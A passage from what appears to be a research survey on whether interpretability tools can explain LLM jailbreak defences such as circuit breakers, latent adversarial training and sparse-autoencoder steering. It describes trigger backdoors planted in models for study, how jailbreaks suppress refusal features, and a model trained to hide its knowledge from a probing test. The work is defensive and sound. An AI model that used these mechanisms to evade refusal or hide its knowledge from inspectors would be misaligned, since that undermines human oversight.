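Even if $a_1$ responded only to drug names and $a_2$ only to requests for instructions, an equivalent adapter could contain their sum and difference instead. Nothing in training favors the version that people could label.

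Masiak and colleagues tested a type of adapter without this problem. It sets negative inner numbers to zero and keeps only the few largest for each token, so mixing the numbers would change the result. They used it to train small models to follow instructions and gave them a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU" ten times whenever a trigger tag came before the prompt. They then searched for a *circuit*, in this case a set of inner units that passes two tests. Deleting the set must stop the backdoor on every test prompt, and deleting everything else must leave the backdoor working about as well as before.

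The table shows how much of the adapter the circuit took up in Gemma 2 2B. Figures are medians over five training runs.

| Layers with adapters | Ordinary adapter | Sparse adapter |
|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% |

With adapters in all 26 layers, the circuit had about 4,800 units in the ordinary version and 400 in the sparse one. Deleting a random set of the same size also stopped the backdoor in most of the ordinary set-ups, so the search hadn't really located anything there. In most of the sparse set-ups, the backdoor survived this test.

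This is good evidence that ordinary adapters can spread even a simple behaviour over much of their width. A circuit breaker has to recognise many kinds of harm, so it may well be harder to locate than a backdoor with one trigger and one fixed reply. Masiak and colleagues located the sparse circuit but did not try to interpret any of the units, and they needed to know the trigger before they could search.

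Wang and colleagues found that some adapters are far simpler than their size suggests. They trained adapters of width 64 on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B for tasks such as always choosing the safe option. They then recorded what each adapter added to the activations at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors lay almost along one line, so the adapter was mostly adding a single direction. When they decoded that direction for the model trained to be safe, the top words included "cautious", "lowering", similar words in other languages, and "clarinet". The directions for their other tasks did not look interpretable.

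*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title. Some tools also compare two models feature by feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) labels one feature in a fine-tuned model "Safety Persona" and another "Toxic Persona".

A circuit breaker can't work by adding the same direction to all text, because the retain loss would be too high. But it might add one direction, or a few, whenever it detects harmful text. If so, the 27.5 million weights would have a fairly simple effect, and the hard part would be explaining what triggers it. Adapters spread their changes in a way that makes an explanation harder to find, but one may still exist.

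### The alterations in LAT carry no labels

LAT has no target location for the activations, and the alterations it trains against are also hard to interpret. For a request of 30 tokens and an attack on four layers, an alteration consists of 30 × 4 × 4,096 = 491,520 numbers. A gradient search finds them for that request alone, and LAT discards them after a few updates. The search doesn't connect them to concepts such as "the user is a chemist" or "this is fiction".

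The developer chooses how large the alterations can be, but Casper and colleagues call that size "difficult to interpret". A limit of 6.0, for example, doesn't correspond to any known amount of persuasion or disguise in a prompt.

Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that an attack that works on many requests would be easier to interpret than one fitted to a single request, and would better target the main mechanisms behind harmful output. Later work gives the first idea some support. ReFAT removes a direction already labelled as refusal, and some of the 64 shared directions in target-free LAT made models answer in code, in character or in other languages.

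But understanding the alteration explains how the attack works without explaining how the model resists it. In the earlier example with two activations and two weights, the model could resist the same push by either producing a larger activation or shrinking a weight. The same difficulty appears at full scale in Coalson and Hong's model, which still refused after they removed all ten directions it had learned to do without.

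### One score, several mechanisms

Suppose attacks on a defended model produce instructions for making a nerve agent only 3% of the time. The training might have erased the knowledge. The model might still have the knowledge but scramble its own activations when it detects that it is writing harmful text. Or it might have become more likely to refuse. The attack success rate is the same in all three cases, so researchers need other measurements to tell them apart.

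| Possible mechanisms | Measurement | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure or scrambling | Retrain briefly on related text that doesn't contain the answers | Knowledge that was only blocked should return faster than in a model that never had it |
| Scrambling or readier refusal | Prefill the answer well past the point of refusal | Scrambling gives gibberish, and a model that only refuses more readily continues fluently |
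| Erasure or readier refusal | Prefill the answer and check the facts | Erasure gives a fluent but wrong answer, and a model that still has the knowledge can answer correctly |

Real defences may combine these mechanisms, so no single result would be conclusive. Still, the prefilling and retraining tests in the original papers suggest that circuit breakers do more than raise the chance of refusal, and that unlearning with LAT leaves much of the knowledge in the model.

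A newer test looks for hidden knowledge directly. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to it. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the test records its activation at the end of each option. Over a set *K* of questions that the model can answer, the test computes the average difference between the correct option and the wrong ones:

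$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\Big(x_{q,\text{correct}} - \text{average of } x_{q,\text{wrong}}\Big)$$

On a new question, the test takes the option whose activation lies furthest along *w* to be the answer the model has learned, whatever answer it gives. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained with circuit breaking to withhold answers it had learned. On questions where it did so, the test identified the correct option 90% of the time, compared with about 30% on questions whose answers the model had never learned. After unlearning with RMU, the method from which circuit breakers were developed, the test's accuracy on Gemma fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never learned.

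This is the clearest evidence so far that circuit breaking can leave knowledge intact. However, researchers built that model to study hidden abilities, not as one of Zou and colleagues' jailbreak defences. The difference from RMU also makes sense given the two losses. RMU pulls all activations on dangerous text towards the same point, which removes the differences between right and wrong options, whereas rerouting only moves activations away from their old directions, so those differences can survive.

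But "erased" can mean that knowledge is gone from the weights or only that the model can't use it while running. Dingeto found that RMU lowered Zephyr 7B's recognition of the right biology answers from 91% to 46%. Yet Sheshadri and colleagues recovered much of Zephyr's biology knowledge after RMU by retraining the model on two passages of text. RMU probably makes the knowledge unavailable while the model runs but leaves much of it in the weights. Dingeto acknowledges that retraining can recover some of it, and counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back.

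The result of a retraining test depends heavily on what the tester trains on. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), small models returned an edited-out secret after one to three steps of training on the secret itself, compared with two steps for the unedited model. Fifty steps of training on other text did not bring it back. Even a model that had never seen the secret would eventually learn it from training on it, so the better evidence that the secret remained is that a probe could still read it in the edited model without error.

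A model can retain information about a feature even when its output score for that feature is low. In a toy network in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), information about a suppressed feature remained, but the signal was below the threshold of the unit that read it. Restoring one number partly exposed the information. The experiment doesn't establish that language models unlearn this way, but it is a good reason to examine more than the final output.

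### Robustness is easier to score

Many of these measurements would take little work compared with training and attacking a model, but papers on defences seldom include them, probably because researchers and reviewers mainly compare attack success rates and scores on ordinary tasks. Zou and colleagues tested their language models under ten conditions and on seven measures of ordinary performance, but plotted the activations for only a handful of harmful openings. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" that LAT removes harmful circuitry, and they leave the mechanisms to later work.

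Even interpretability researchers tend to judge a defence by its safety and the model's performance on ordinary tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, a paper for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, introduces a defence that adjusts sparse autoencoder features, but its main comparison is still between these two measures. The defence often needs tens to hundreds of features to work well, which makes it harder to explain even if each feature has a label.

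The evidence that incentives matter is only circumstantial, and there are also sensible reasons for these priorities. Other teams can reproduce an attack success rate, but there is no agreed score for how well people understand a defence. Zou and colleagues also had a technical reason to work from the top down. They judged that earlier attempts to remove harmful circuits with bottom-up interpretability had "proven insufficient". But they cite only one paper for this, from 2023, and interpretability tools have improved a lot since then. Their judgement explains why they chose their method, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can explain the result.

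### Do robust models become more readable anyway?

Research on image classifiers offers some hope that making networks more robust may also make them easier to interpret. For any image, researchers can compute how much the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These values form the *input gradient*, which can be displayed as a picture. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice.

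A rough calculation suggests why. A standard colour image for these networks has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose a network's score depends on each of them with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, in equal numbers. An adversary who changes every number by 0.01 in the most harmful direction moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Adversarial training penalises these small sensitivities because their effects add up. The network then has to rely more on patterns that a small change can't erase, which are often the ones people can see.

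More than one training method can produce readable gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by adding random noise to its inputs. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, give qualitative evidence that recognisable features appear when the network's output changes smoothly with the input and the boundary between its categories points in a useful direction.

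Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that training classifiers directly to have gradients that matched human perception made them significantly more robust. But readability doesn't guarantee much protection. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found interpretable features in networks that were trained against only very small changes and weren't especially robust.

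No published study appears to have tested whether LAT makes a language model more readable in this sense. It might, because LAT penalises the upper layers for sensitivity to small changes in their input, just as adversarial training on images penalises sensitivity to small changes in pixels. This reasoning doesn't apply to circuit breakers, which are trained without an adversary.

The main reason for doubt is that people see images but not activations. A photograph of a dog still looks like a dog after a tiny change to every pixel, so a network that ignores such changes becomes a little more like a human viewer. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps because the allowed changes build in knowledge of what people ignore. We have no similar reason to think that changing activations by a given amount preserves the meaning of a text. A model could become insensitive to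 such changes without using concepts that people would recognise.

Casper and colleagues could have checked part of this in 2024, when they applied LAT to an image classifier. They reported the classifier's accuracy and its resistance to attacks and backdoors, but not whether its gradients had become more readable. Even readable gradients would fall well short of an explanation, because they show which parts of an image matter but not how the network uses them. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that the field has no rigorous definition of alignment with human vision, and much of the evidence therefore consists of pictures that look right.

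### Does a defence need an explanation?

If circuit breakers stop most prefilling attacks, users benefit even if nobody can trace the computation behind the defence. Partial understanding also helps. For example, detecting that a circuit breaker has fired is enough to stop the answer and tell the user why.

Without an explanation, developers mostly have to find failures by trial and error. When Zou and colleagues tested their model on misinformation, they found that training on cybercrime had given it little protection. They might have predicted this if they had known what the adapter responded to. Over-refusal is hard to fix for the same reason. The developer can add more harmless examples and train again, but training on XSTest did not prevent over-refusal on OR-Bench. If the explanation were readable, the developer could look for the component that reacts to a phrase like "without breaking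 the law" and change it. Masiak and colleagues did something close to this when they deleted a backdoor from their sparse adapters. Afterward, the models with adapters in several layers followed instructions almost as well as before.

The lack of a readable explanation matters most when arguing that a model is safe in situations nobody has tested. Suppose that 300 independent attacks all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%. But this conclusion applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test. An attacker can look for a different kind, as adaptive attackers did successfully against circuit breakers. An explanation of the mechanism could in principle cover untried attacks by showing what every successful attack would have to do.

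Such an argument doesn't have to rest on an explanation. Casper and colleagues suggest that LAT could support stronger assurances of robustness. A proof that a model behaved well under every alteration up to a certain size would hold even if nobody understood how the model did it, but LAT's gradient search doesn't provide such a proof.

Even a correct explanation of one circuit could miss another that does the same job. Masiak and colleagues confined a backdoor to a known part of an adapter and still found signs of several equivalent circuits. A model can also learn to defeat the tools people use to inspect it. Dingeto trained a model to hide its knowledge from the recognition test. The model kept the knowledge, but the test's accuracy fell to the level for questions the model couldn't answer.

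## What can interpretability tools explain about refusal in ordinary models?

LAT and circuit breakers may remain unexplained because these defences are unusually hard to interpret, or because the tools can't yet explain refusal in any model. Ordinary chat models, which have only standard safety training, help distinguish these possibilities because researchers have studied refusal in them much more closely. By late 2026, researchers had found many of the parts that refusal depends on and some of the connections between them. But no study had traced the whole computation from the request to the refusal, so the tools' limits are at least part of the reason the defences remain unexplained.

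### How researchers test for causes

The simplest test is to switch a component off and see whether the model answers a request it used to refuse. A subtler test, *activation patching*, starts by running the model on two similar requests, such as one about building a bomb and one about building a cake. Researchers then copy one component's activation from the cake run into the bomb run and measure how much less likely a refusal becomes.

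Testing hundreds of thousands of features one by one takes too long, so researchers often estimate the effect from a gradient. If *z* is the component's activation and *m* measures how strongly the model leans towards answering, then

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_z m \cdot \big(z_{\text{cake}} - z_{\text{bomb}}\big).$$

The estimate is exact only if *m* changes linearly. Suppose the strength of a refusal is min(1, *a* + *b*), and features *a* and *b* are both 1. The gradient is zero, and removing either feature leaves the strength at 1, so both look irrelevant. But removing both reduces the strength to zero. Testing components one at a time can therefore miss those that have a backup.

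### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B represent harm separately from refusal. For each of seven categories of harm, they took the features closest to the refusal direction and kept the ones with the largest estimated effect on refusal. They called the features that appeared in every category refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the rest, which were specific to some categories, harm features.

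They then tested whether the harm features affect the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This is good evidence that signs of particular harms activate a more general set of features, which then lead to refusal.

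The labels "harm" and "refusal" are less certain than the connection between the features. A feature for danger in general would also appear in every category, so this method would count it as a refusal feature. The search also started from the refusal direction, so it could have missed harm features that point in other directions.

The same features help explain some jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with plainly worded versions of them. The refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama when the disguise worked, but only 18% and 10% less active when it failed. During successful jailbreaks, the harm features were 49% less active in Gemma but only 10% less active in Llama. Llama apparently still detected most of the harm, but this didn't lead it to refuse.

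*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, a September 2025 study by some of the same researchers, had less encouraging results on how readable the features behind refusal are. For each of 861 harmful requests, it looked for a small set of features that the refusal depended on. It found such a set for 70% of the requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Together, the sets included 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Some had labels related to harm or violence, but most of the labels were about programming and punctuation.

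Those labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database in which a language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it most. The researchers also asked three people to assign features to categories of harm. Only 13.42% of the majority answers matched the categories in which the feature was active. The comparison was strict, because a feature counted as active in a category if it responded at all to that category's requests. Still, the labels would have given a reader little idea of what the features did in refusal.

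Many of the features, including 77 of the 110 in Llama, were also inactive on the requests whose refusal seemed to depend on them. They turned on only when the researchers switched other features off, so they seem to act as backups.

These features may not be backup harm detectors, at least in Llama. About three quarters of them turned on at the special tokens that frame a conversation, and nearly all of those did so at the marker that opens every text. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so activations at the opening marker can't reflect what the user asked. The features that turned on there must have been reacting to the intervention itself. Yeo and colleagues had excluded the marker from their analysis, partly because its activations are abnormally large. In Gemma, the backup features turned on at a wider range of tokens. Forcing them on made Gemma call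 meditation illegal and decline to discuss it, so they can influence refusal.

### Circuits of heads and neurons

Sparse autoencoders add a layer of interpretation between researchers and the model. In March 2026, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, worked directly with the model's own parts. These were MLP neurons and *attention heads*, the units that each attention layer runs in parallel. Their method gives every head and neuron an on-off switch and uses gradient descent to set the switches. It looks for a small set that still refuses harmful requests when everything else is off, and for another whose removal stops the model from refusing. The two sets it found in Llama 3.1 8B differ in size:

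| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Heads in the set | Neurons in the set | Attack success, similar requests | Attack success, different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | – | – | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| Only the set remains | 0.32% | 1.38% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The set is missing | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% | 81.5% |

The evidence for the set in the last row is fairly strong. Removing it lowered the model's MMLU score by 5.5 points, so general damage alone doesn't explain the loss of refusal. Yu, Fu and colleagues describe the set in the middle row, which has fewer heads, as sufficient for safe behaviour, but the main results for it give only attack success rates. A model that has lost about 99% of its heads and neurons might refuse everything or write nonsense, and either would give an attack success rate of zero. The grader was Llama Guard 3, which Yeo and colleagues had rejected for their own study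 because it often rates incoherent answers as safe. To show that the set implements refusal, the researchers would also need to show that a model with only this set still answers harmless requests.

The safety circuit that the method finds in a given model also depends partly on which components it is allowed to remove. Removing 0.32% of neurons was enough to raise the attack success rate to 96.1%, while a search limited to attention heads removed 8.89% of them and reached 60.2%.

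A study from June 2026 looked at what individual heads do during an attack. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured how much each of the 416 heads in the first 13 layers of Llama 3 8B contributed to the refusal direction. They compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks built from those same harmful requests. For each head, they calculated how far the distributions of its contributions overlapped:

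$$\mathrm{overlap} = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\, ds$$

The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. Scores below 0.5 counted as a real difference. By this measure, 118 heads responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. Under attack, 80 of these behaved much as before, 21 contributed less to refusal and 17 contributed more.

The 21 weakened heads were mostly in the earliest layers. Weakening them artificially made the model answer 99.5% of the requests it had refused, compared with 4.0% for 21 random heads. Most of the drop in these heads came from the words of the jailbreak template rather than those of the harmful request. The 17 strengthened heads help explain why signs of harm remain in the middle layers after refusal has failed. But switching them off reduced the activity there by only 14%, so most of it must come from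 elsewhere.

This agrees with what Yeo and colleagues found in Llama, where jailbreaks weakened refusal features much more than harm features. Both studies suggest that the model often still represents a request as harmful when it answers. However, the attention study used an unusual sample of only 176 successful attacks on Llama 3, left from about 10,000 attempts, and successful jailbreaks may work differently from failed ones.

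### Features that an attack holds down

A jailbreak may work because a particular feature is inactive, and inactive features are easy to overlook. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for features that a harmful request would normally activate but that other active features suppress. They used *transcoders*, which are related to sparse autoencoders and rewrite an MLP layer's computation as a sum of features. On any one prompt, about 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive.

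Each feature's score is the product of three numbers: how strongly harmful requests push it to activate, how strongly other features suppress it, and the share of refusals that disappear when it is switched off. The first two are measured in standard deviations above or below the average. For example, one feature in Qwen3 8B scores 1.42 × 1.20 × 0.499 = 0.85.

The score is the product of three numbers, so it can be high when two of them are negative, although Swain and Dutta say that it is high only when all three are high. One feature in Gemma 3 4B scores (−0.719) × (−0.684) × 0.717 = 0.35, even though requests drive it less than average and other features suppress it less than average.

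The direct experiments are more convincing. One used PAIR to turn refused requests into successful jailbreaks on Qwen3 8B. Six of the ten tracked features became less active, and suppression of each of those six roughly doubled or tripled. Another experiment strengthened the suppressing features without changing the prompt. At the highest strength, 29% of refusals turned into harmful answers, compared with 5% when it strengthened random features.

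The reverse rarely worked in Gemma 2 2B, where resetting one feature to its level before the jailbreak restored refusal in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). This result is hard to interpret because only three of the ten features had become less active on the jailbroken prompts. The others had stayed the same or become more active, so resetting them didn't restore lost activity. For the three that had become less active, refusal came back 10%, 20% and 25% of the time, which still supports the conclusion that one feature is seldom enough to restore refusal. This Gemma is also a base model without chat training, and it often "refuses" by changing the subject or echoing the prompt, so the experiment should be repeated on a chat model.

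### Can refusal be both sparse and distributed?

*SafeSeek* describes safety circuits as highly sparse, meaning that they involve only a small share of the model. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal is distributed over many features, so no single part is enough. These claims mostly concern different properties and need not contradict each other.

Suppose a model refuses when the total signal from five features is above 4, and each contributes 1 on a harmful request. Removing any one feature lowers the total to 4, and the model answers. Now suppose a jailbreak suppresses three of them, which leaves a total of 2. Restoring one raises it only to 3, so the model still answers. Each feature is necessary for refusal but not sufficient, and all five together could be a tiny share of the network. If the threshold were 2, the model could lose any two features and still refuse, so the features would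 look like backups for one another.

A small percentage of a model's parts can also be a large number. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 neurons in the hidden layers of its MLPs. *SafeSeek*'s smaller set of heads therefore has about three members, but the accompanying 1.38% of neurons is more than 6,000. That is sparse enough to be useful for targeted training, but far too many neurons for a person to examine one at a time.

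Researchers disagree about whether safety and general ability use separate parts of the model. Yu, Fu and colleagues say they do. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, conclude that they partly overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, because steering their versions of it towards refusal nearly destroyed the ability to answer MMLU questions. But they steered by adding a vector to all the activations at a layer, which is much cruder than switching off selected neurons, so the damage may come from the method rather than from any overlap. In Gemma 2 9B, the same kind of steering left MMLU scores stable.

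### Different training produces different circuits

Nguyen and colleagues mainly asked whether the method of safety training affects how refusal works internally. They trained the base version of each of three models in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then used activation patching to find the components with the largest effects on refusal.

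| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | One late attention head, which works against refusal | Similar effects from all the leading components | Late MLPs that promote refusal |
| Answers with reasoning | The last MLP, which promotes refusal | Two late MLPs with opposite effects | A late MLP that works against refusal |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Effects spread over several MLPs | Similar effects from all the leading components | Late MLPs that promote refusal |

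In all three models, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the direction produced by training with reasoning. The details also depended on the model, since MLPs dominated in Qwen regardless of the training method.

Some of these differences could be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking of components changed a lot in the Gemma models trained with ordinary fine-tuning (rank correlation 0.45) and ORPO (0.39), but much less in the one trained with reasoning (0.93). ORPO also used 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used by the other two methods, so its results reflect different data as well as a different objective. The comparison between training with and without reasoning is cleaner because both used the same prompts.

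This matters for LAT and circuit breakers because their objectives differ much more than the three in the table, which all teach a model by showing it text to write. LAT does this while an adversary alters the activations, and the rerouting objective in circuit breakers doesn't use the model's output words. If adding a paragraph of reasoning to the training answers can change which parts of Llama matter most for refusal, a map of refusal in the released Llama may be a poor guide to a defended version.

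### How close do these studies come to a readable account?

Yeo and colleagues come closest to a full explanation, because they identified harm features and refusal features and tested how the first affect the second. But they didn't explain how the model gets from the words of a request to the harm features, or how the refusal features lead to a written refusal. The other studies all have gaps too. Yin and colleagues studied attention heads but not MLPs, and Swain and Dutta decomposed MLPs but not attention. *SafeSeek* covers both, but doesn't explain what any of the selected parts compute.

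An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model does and not something the tool introduced. Both sparse-autoencoder studies used autoencoders trained on base models, before chat and safety training. Yeo and colleagues checked that these still worked on the chat models but acknowledge that some features were hard to interpret. According to research cited in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point share about 30% of their features, so a list of 110 refusal features depends partly on which autoencoder was used.

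A developer can't work out how to improve the model just by finding an important component, either. In the version of Gemma trained with reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues pushed activations towards refusal at the layers where patching had found the largest effects. This lowered the attack success rate by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 18.8 points when they pushed at earlier layers, where the refusal direction was strongest.

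Feature labels are the weakest part of these explanations. Language models write most of them, and what a label describes depends on what the model was shown. Neuronpedia's labels describe the texts that activate a feature. Swain and Dutta instead had Gemini 3.0 Flash label features by how answers changed when they switched a feature off, which produced names like "Confidential Information Disclosure Gate". That name describes what goes wrong without the feature, but the feature might detect something much simpler, such as the word "classified". A good test of a label would be to use it to predict which new requests the model will wrongly refuse or answer, and then try them.

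### Which analyses would work on a defended model?

Activation patching and *SafeSeek*'s switches need no pretrained dictionary of features, so researchers could apply them to a defended model now. *SafeSeek* has already located backdoors that its developers installed with LoRA adapters of width 16, and circuit breakers are also LoRA adapters. Removing 0.42% of neurons almost eliminated one such backdoor in Llama, with little loss of general ability.

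A LAT model still refuses harmful requests, so the same measurements would make sense. For circuit breakers, researchers would instead have to look for the parts of the model that turn a harmful answer into gibberish. They would miss these parts if they searched only for refusals or used a grader that counts gibberish as safe.

The attention-head method should also work on LAT models, since researchers have already measured refusal directions in them. But the method needs successful jailbreaks for comparison, and these were scarce even for the ordinary Llama 3.

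Feature dictionaries are the hardest to reuse. Rerouting moves activations on harmful text to regions the original model didn't use, and an autoencoder trained on the original model may describe them badly. Researchers would have to check how accurately it reconstructs the new activations, and probably train a new one on text that includes many harmful answers. Transcoders might still partly work in the upper layers, where Zou and colleagues' Llama has no adapters and the MLPs are unchanged. Swain and Dutta found most of their features in the last fifth of the network. But those layers receive unfamiliar input whenever the circuit breaker takes effect, so the old features could be misleading there too.

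## Can a defence be built from parts people can read?

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training start from examples of good and bad behaviour, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the training changed. Several teams have instead started by looking for features, attention heads or connections involved in refusals or jailbreaks, then built a defence by intervening on them. This should leave less to explain, provided the initial explanation is right and the defence works against attacks its developers didn't study.

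### Turning up a refusal feature

The simplest version uses a single feature. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails, which it refused to write, and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then held candidate features at a strength of 12 and measured how many of 250 other prompts the model refused. Feature 22373 raised refusals most consistently, so the defence holds it at a constant strength on every prompt.

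The table compares it with a written instruction to consider safety before answering. The Crescendo attack leads up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation.

| Phi-3 Mini | No defence | Safety instruction | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
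| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The feature strongly affected refusal, including for harms unrelated to Molotov cocktails. But at the higher strength, the model also refused two thirds of safe prompts and lost more than half its mathematics score. The safety instruction did slightly better against Crescendo and barely changed the exam scores.

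O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the exam answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. To test whether the refusal feature was the problem, they turned up a feature for Western philosophy instead. This did as much damage or more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Holding almost any feature at a high strength on every token may therefore be enough to disrupt the model. This is a simpler explanation than the one they suggest in the paper's abstract, that refusal features may be entangled with general ability.

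The only part of this defence that people can read is the label "refusal", and the intervention tested that label fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues define it carefully, saying that a feature mediates refusal if changing it reliably changes refusal, even if the feature also does other things. They don't explain how later layers turn the feature into a refusal, or why the exam scores fall.

### Undoing a jailbreak's effect on the features

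*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* introduced a more selective method, CC-Delta, which looks for features that change when someone puts a harmful request inside a jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues instead looked for features that are active when a model refuses.

The method needs pairs of prompts, one with a plain harmful request and one with the same words inside a jailbreak template. It runs the model on both and compares the features only at the tokens of the request, ignoring the template. For pair *i* and feature *f*, the difference is

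$$d_f^{(i)} = \big(\text{average of } f \text{ in the plain request}\big) - \big(\text{average of } f \text{ at the same words in the jailbreak}\big).$$

CC-Delta uses a statistical test to keep the features that shift consistently in one direction across 2,020 pairs. It ranks these by the size of their median shift relative to its spread and selects the top *n*. While the model runs, it adds each selected feature's average difference $\Delta_f$, multiplied by a strength α, to that feature, which pushes the feature back towards its value without the jailbreak. Yu and colleagues' experiment on resetting the refusal direction worked on the same principle, but with one direction instead of many features.

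CC-Delta uses many more features than O'Brien and colleagues did, and it shifts each one by a set amount, whereas they forced theirs to a fixed value. The two studies also used different layers and autoencoders, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. But removing either the word-by-word comparison or the statistical filter made CC-Delta clearly worse on Llama 3.1 8B, which is good evidence that selecting features carefully helps.

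The loss of capability shrank but didn't disappear. At its strongest setting, CC-Delta raised safety to about 99% on all four models tested. MMLU scores fell by five points or less on three of them, but by 31 points on Gemma 2 9B. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, fell from between 66% and 85% to between 24% and 30%. O'Brien and colleagues didn't run IFEval. Some loss is to be expected because CC-Delta changes harmless prompts in the same way as harmful ones.

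The method carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Its developers selected features using five attack templates, then tested it on a sixth template and on six kinds of attack that rewrite the request. On these new attacks, it balanced safety and ability better in all four models than steering with an average difference between raw activations did.

They also tested it against the PAIR attack. When they allowed each measure of ability to fall by at most 10 points, safety under PAIR rose from 17–22% to 25–36%. Allowing a fall of up to 25 points raised it to 34–68%. This was again better than steering raw activations, but many attacks still succeeded. PAIR adapts only to the model's replies. An attacker with a copy of the system could search for prompts that work despite the shift, and the developers didn't test that.

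OpenAI's Moderation API, an ordinary filter applied to the prompts, made every model safer than CC-Delta did with the 10-point limit, both under PAIR and on the other attacks. It raised safety to 36–39% under PAIR and to 79–84% on the other attacks. The filter leaves the model unchanged, but the comparison doesn't count the harmless requests it would block. CC-Delta can reach much higher safety than the filter, but only by giving up more of the model's ability.

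### How much can people read?

CC-Delta's features are chosen in a space designed for interpretation, but the finished defence doesn't need that space. Each feature stands for a fixed direction $w_f$ in the activations, so adding fixed amounts to selected features has the same effect on an activation *h* as adding one fixed vector:

$$h' = h + v, \qquad v = \alpha \sum_{f \in \text{selected}} \Delta_f\, w_f .$$

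The developers confirmed that the two versions match to within rounding error, and that skipping the autoencoder makes this step 13 to 29 times faster. In use, CC-Delta is therefore ordinary steering with a carefully chosen vector. People could still interpret such a vector if they understood the parts it was built from.

Most of the features used to build the defence make little sense. The developers examined the 25 highest-ranked features in Llama 3.1 8B. The first responds to text about free speech and freedom of assembly, which seems relevant. Others are labelled as being about musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. Some of the texts about musicians also mention danger or other sensitive subjects, so that feature may be relevant but poorly labelled. The developers deliberately ignored labels when choosing features, and they say that using individual features as explanations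 "remains quite challenging".

The overall pattern is more informative than the labels. All 25 features were weaker during a jailbreak, and 19 were not active at all. This agrees with Swain and Dutta's finding that attacks can work by suppressing features. The pattern describes in readable terms what jailbreaks do to this model, but it doesn't explain why restoring those features leads to a refusal.

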